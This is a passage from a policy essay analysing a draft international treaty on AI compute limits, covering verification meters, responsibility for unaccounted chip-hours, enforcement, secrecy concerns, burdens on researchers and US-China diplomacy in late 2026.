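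Equipment failures need their own time limit. If the meters on 1,000 chips failed for a day, those chips could do about 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP unobserved. That is above the reporting threshold but far below the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which they would need 29 days to reach. An agreement could therefore give an operator a day to repair a meter without much risk of a banned run, and require it to switch the chips off if the repair took longer. The rule would apply whether the failure was accidental or deliberate, so inspectors would not have to prove intent before acting.

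The agreement also needs a rule for missing evidence. It could treat work with lost records as unaccounted for unless the operator reported the loss promptly and a separate measurement supported the operator's explanation.

### Who answers for the missing computing

Suppose a developer in one country rents chips from a cloud company in a second, and the chips are in a third. Inspectors find 700,000 chip-hours that they cannot match to any verified job. The draft makes each state responsible for companies in its jurisdiction, so all three governments might have to account for those hours, and each could blame the others.

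Each party could be held responsible for the records it keeps. The cloud company would log which customer had which chips and when, and the customer would declare what it ran. If the meters showed activity on chips that nobody had rented, the cloud company would have to explain it. If the log matched the meters but the customer could not produce its files, the customer would be at fault. The country hosting the data centre would answer for any refusal to admit inspectors. Under the draft, customers from outside the coalition could still rent monitored chips, but their governments would have no treaty duties, so the host country would have to take responsibility for those customers.

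A developer could also split one run between several cloud companies. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026), a national security website, distinguishes this from the problem of finding a secret cluster, because inspectors may know about every chip without knowing that the jobs belong together. Ten jobs of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each would appear in separate reports. To connect them, the verifier would need to know who ultimately controls each customer and which checkpoint each job started from.

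A company may carry out an illegal run without its government's knowledge. The draft requires a state that discovers such a run to report and stop it, which lets an honest government separate itself from the offender. An agreement could strengthen the incentive to report by imposing lighter consequences on states that promptly report violations and prosecute the company, while reserving the full penalties for states that hide or order them.

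### From sanctions to force

If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violating state give up chips or call for sanctions. The same consensus rule appears to apply to the finding, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

The draft allows states to act despite such a block. When there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any state in the coalition may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, normally after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The state that acts must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

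This leaves a large gap between a request for clarification and the use of force. The draft also presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. On a strict reading, this presumption would cover a university that ran an oversized training job by mistake, although any response would still have to be necessary and proportionate. States would have more options between clarification and force if penalties grew with the amount of unexplained computing, or if an inspection went ahead unless most of the Council objected.

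A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and remove its covered chips or make them permanently inoperable, under supervision. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger barriers to withdrawal, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but left these out of the text.

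### The secrecy objection

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than technical calculations, because inspections also gave the other side opportunities to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

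The essay argues that AI makes this conflict worse, because better verification can create new problems. A verifier that receives regular totals from a laboratory might use AI to work out how often the laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. States would also have to consider what better software might extract from the same records in ten years. If they therefore withheld more data, the remaining uncertainty would give domestic opponents grounds to demand more inspections.

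It compares AI with two older technologies, missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who examine one may also learn trade secrets. AI clusters are as visible as silos but, like fermenters, they can be used for both permitted and forbidden work.

A defender of verification can answer that inspectors do not need to see everything they check, since trusted clusters and supervised meter readings would keep most secrets from them. The essay calls for this separation, which it names filterability, and says the inspected state should be able to confirm what inspectors collected and kept. It describes the idea as unproven against a determined state. Deleting old records would limit what future software could reveal, but it would also prevent inspectors from re-examining them.

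The draft makes the secrecy problem harder than it has to be. The technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, including information about training runs in other countries. The website version, which keeps those details within the agency, would be easier for other states to accept. Low thresholds add to the problem because simple meters, which reveal relatively little, are too inaccurate to detect 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on a large cluster, so the verifier would need detailed job records. A higher limit would let the verifier rely more on meters.

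Military data centres are the hardest case. The draft allows less foreign access to sensitive sites and uses more automated monitoring instead. Some governments would refuse to join without that exception, but it would also give a state an obvious place to hide a banned run.

War on the Rocks also argues that technology alone cannot secure an agreement. States will accept monitoring if each would rather have warning of the other's progress than keep its own progress secret. A state that expects a lead in AI to give it a permanent advantage has little reason to agree.

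### Harmless work and concentrated power

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A small company or university laboratory could reach it with an ordinary research project, and would then have to hand over its code and data and wait for two foreign governments to approve the run. The drafters write that models trained at this scale have so far appeared harmless.

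The draft treaty sets low compute thresholds because algorithms improve. By one cited estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. Monitoring smaller runs would show the technical body how quickly this was happening. The draft also allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and it lets people use existing models.

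These replies make a better case for collecting information about small runs than for requiring permission for them. A short notice, with random checks afterwards, would reveal much of the same progress with less burden on researchers. If algorithms kept improving, the technical body would also have to keep lowering the draft's own limits, and each reduction would make the accounting harder. The drafters therefore also want to ban much AI research, which would burden scientists more than any reporting rule.

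Critics could also object to how much power the draft gives to two governments, since US and Chinese inspectors could refuse any run between the two thresholds in any member state. The Executive Council could amend the treaty by consensus, without a vote of the other member states. The head of the technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately for up to 30 days if delay posed a security risk.

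The drafters answer that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, that a small council can act quickly, and that other influential states could join it. Each member's veto also limits what the other can impose, but the vetoes protect only states with seats on the Council. States without seats would be better protected if a wider group had to approve changes to the limits, and if they could appeal when a training run is refused. The website version of the treaty moves partly in this direction by requiring a two-thirds vote of the Council for exemptions.

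### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments have agreed to far less than the draft proposes. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and discuss how to keep humans in control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two sides had also agreed to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other.

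The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

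None of these reported commitments involves declaring chips, reporting training runs or inspecting data centres. The US and China still treat computing power mainly as a trade issue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US announced its rule on remote access to chips, which China opposed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disagreements.

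The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six US companies signed on 29 September, also leaves out compute reporting. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four measures: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an independent auditor and a supervising committee of the board. These measures concern how models behave and whether safeguards work, and none requires a company to declare its chips or report how it used them.

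The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor and no standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the US committee that reviews foreign investments judges the accord by the standards the committee must apply to its own agreements, which have to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former member criticises the statement that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the measures, because nobody could show that a company had broken it. An auditor could still help with compute accounting if a later agreement gave it access to meters and job records.

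The MIRI drafters had expected governments to start with modest steps. Their plan begins with joint declarations, followed by secure communication channels similar to the new incident channel. At the same stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on the locations and capacities of the data centres behind their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs. These reports and notices would give a verifier its first declarations to check, though they would not limit what anyone could train.
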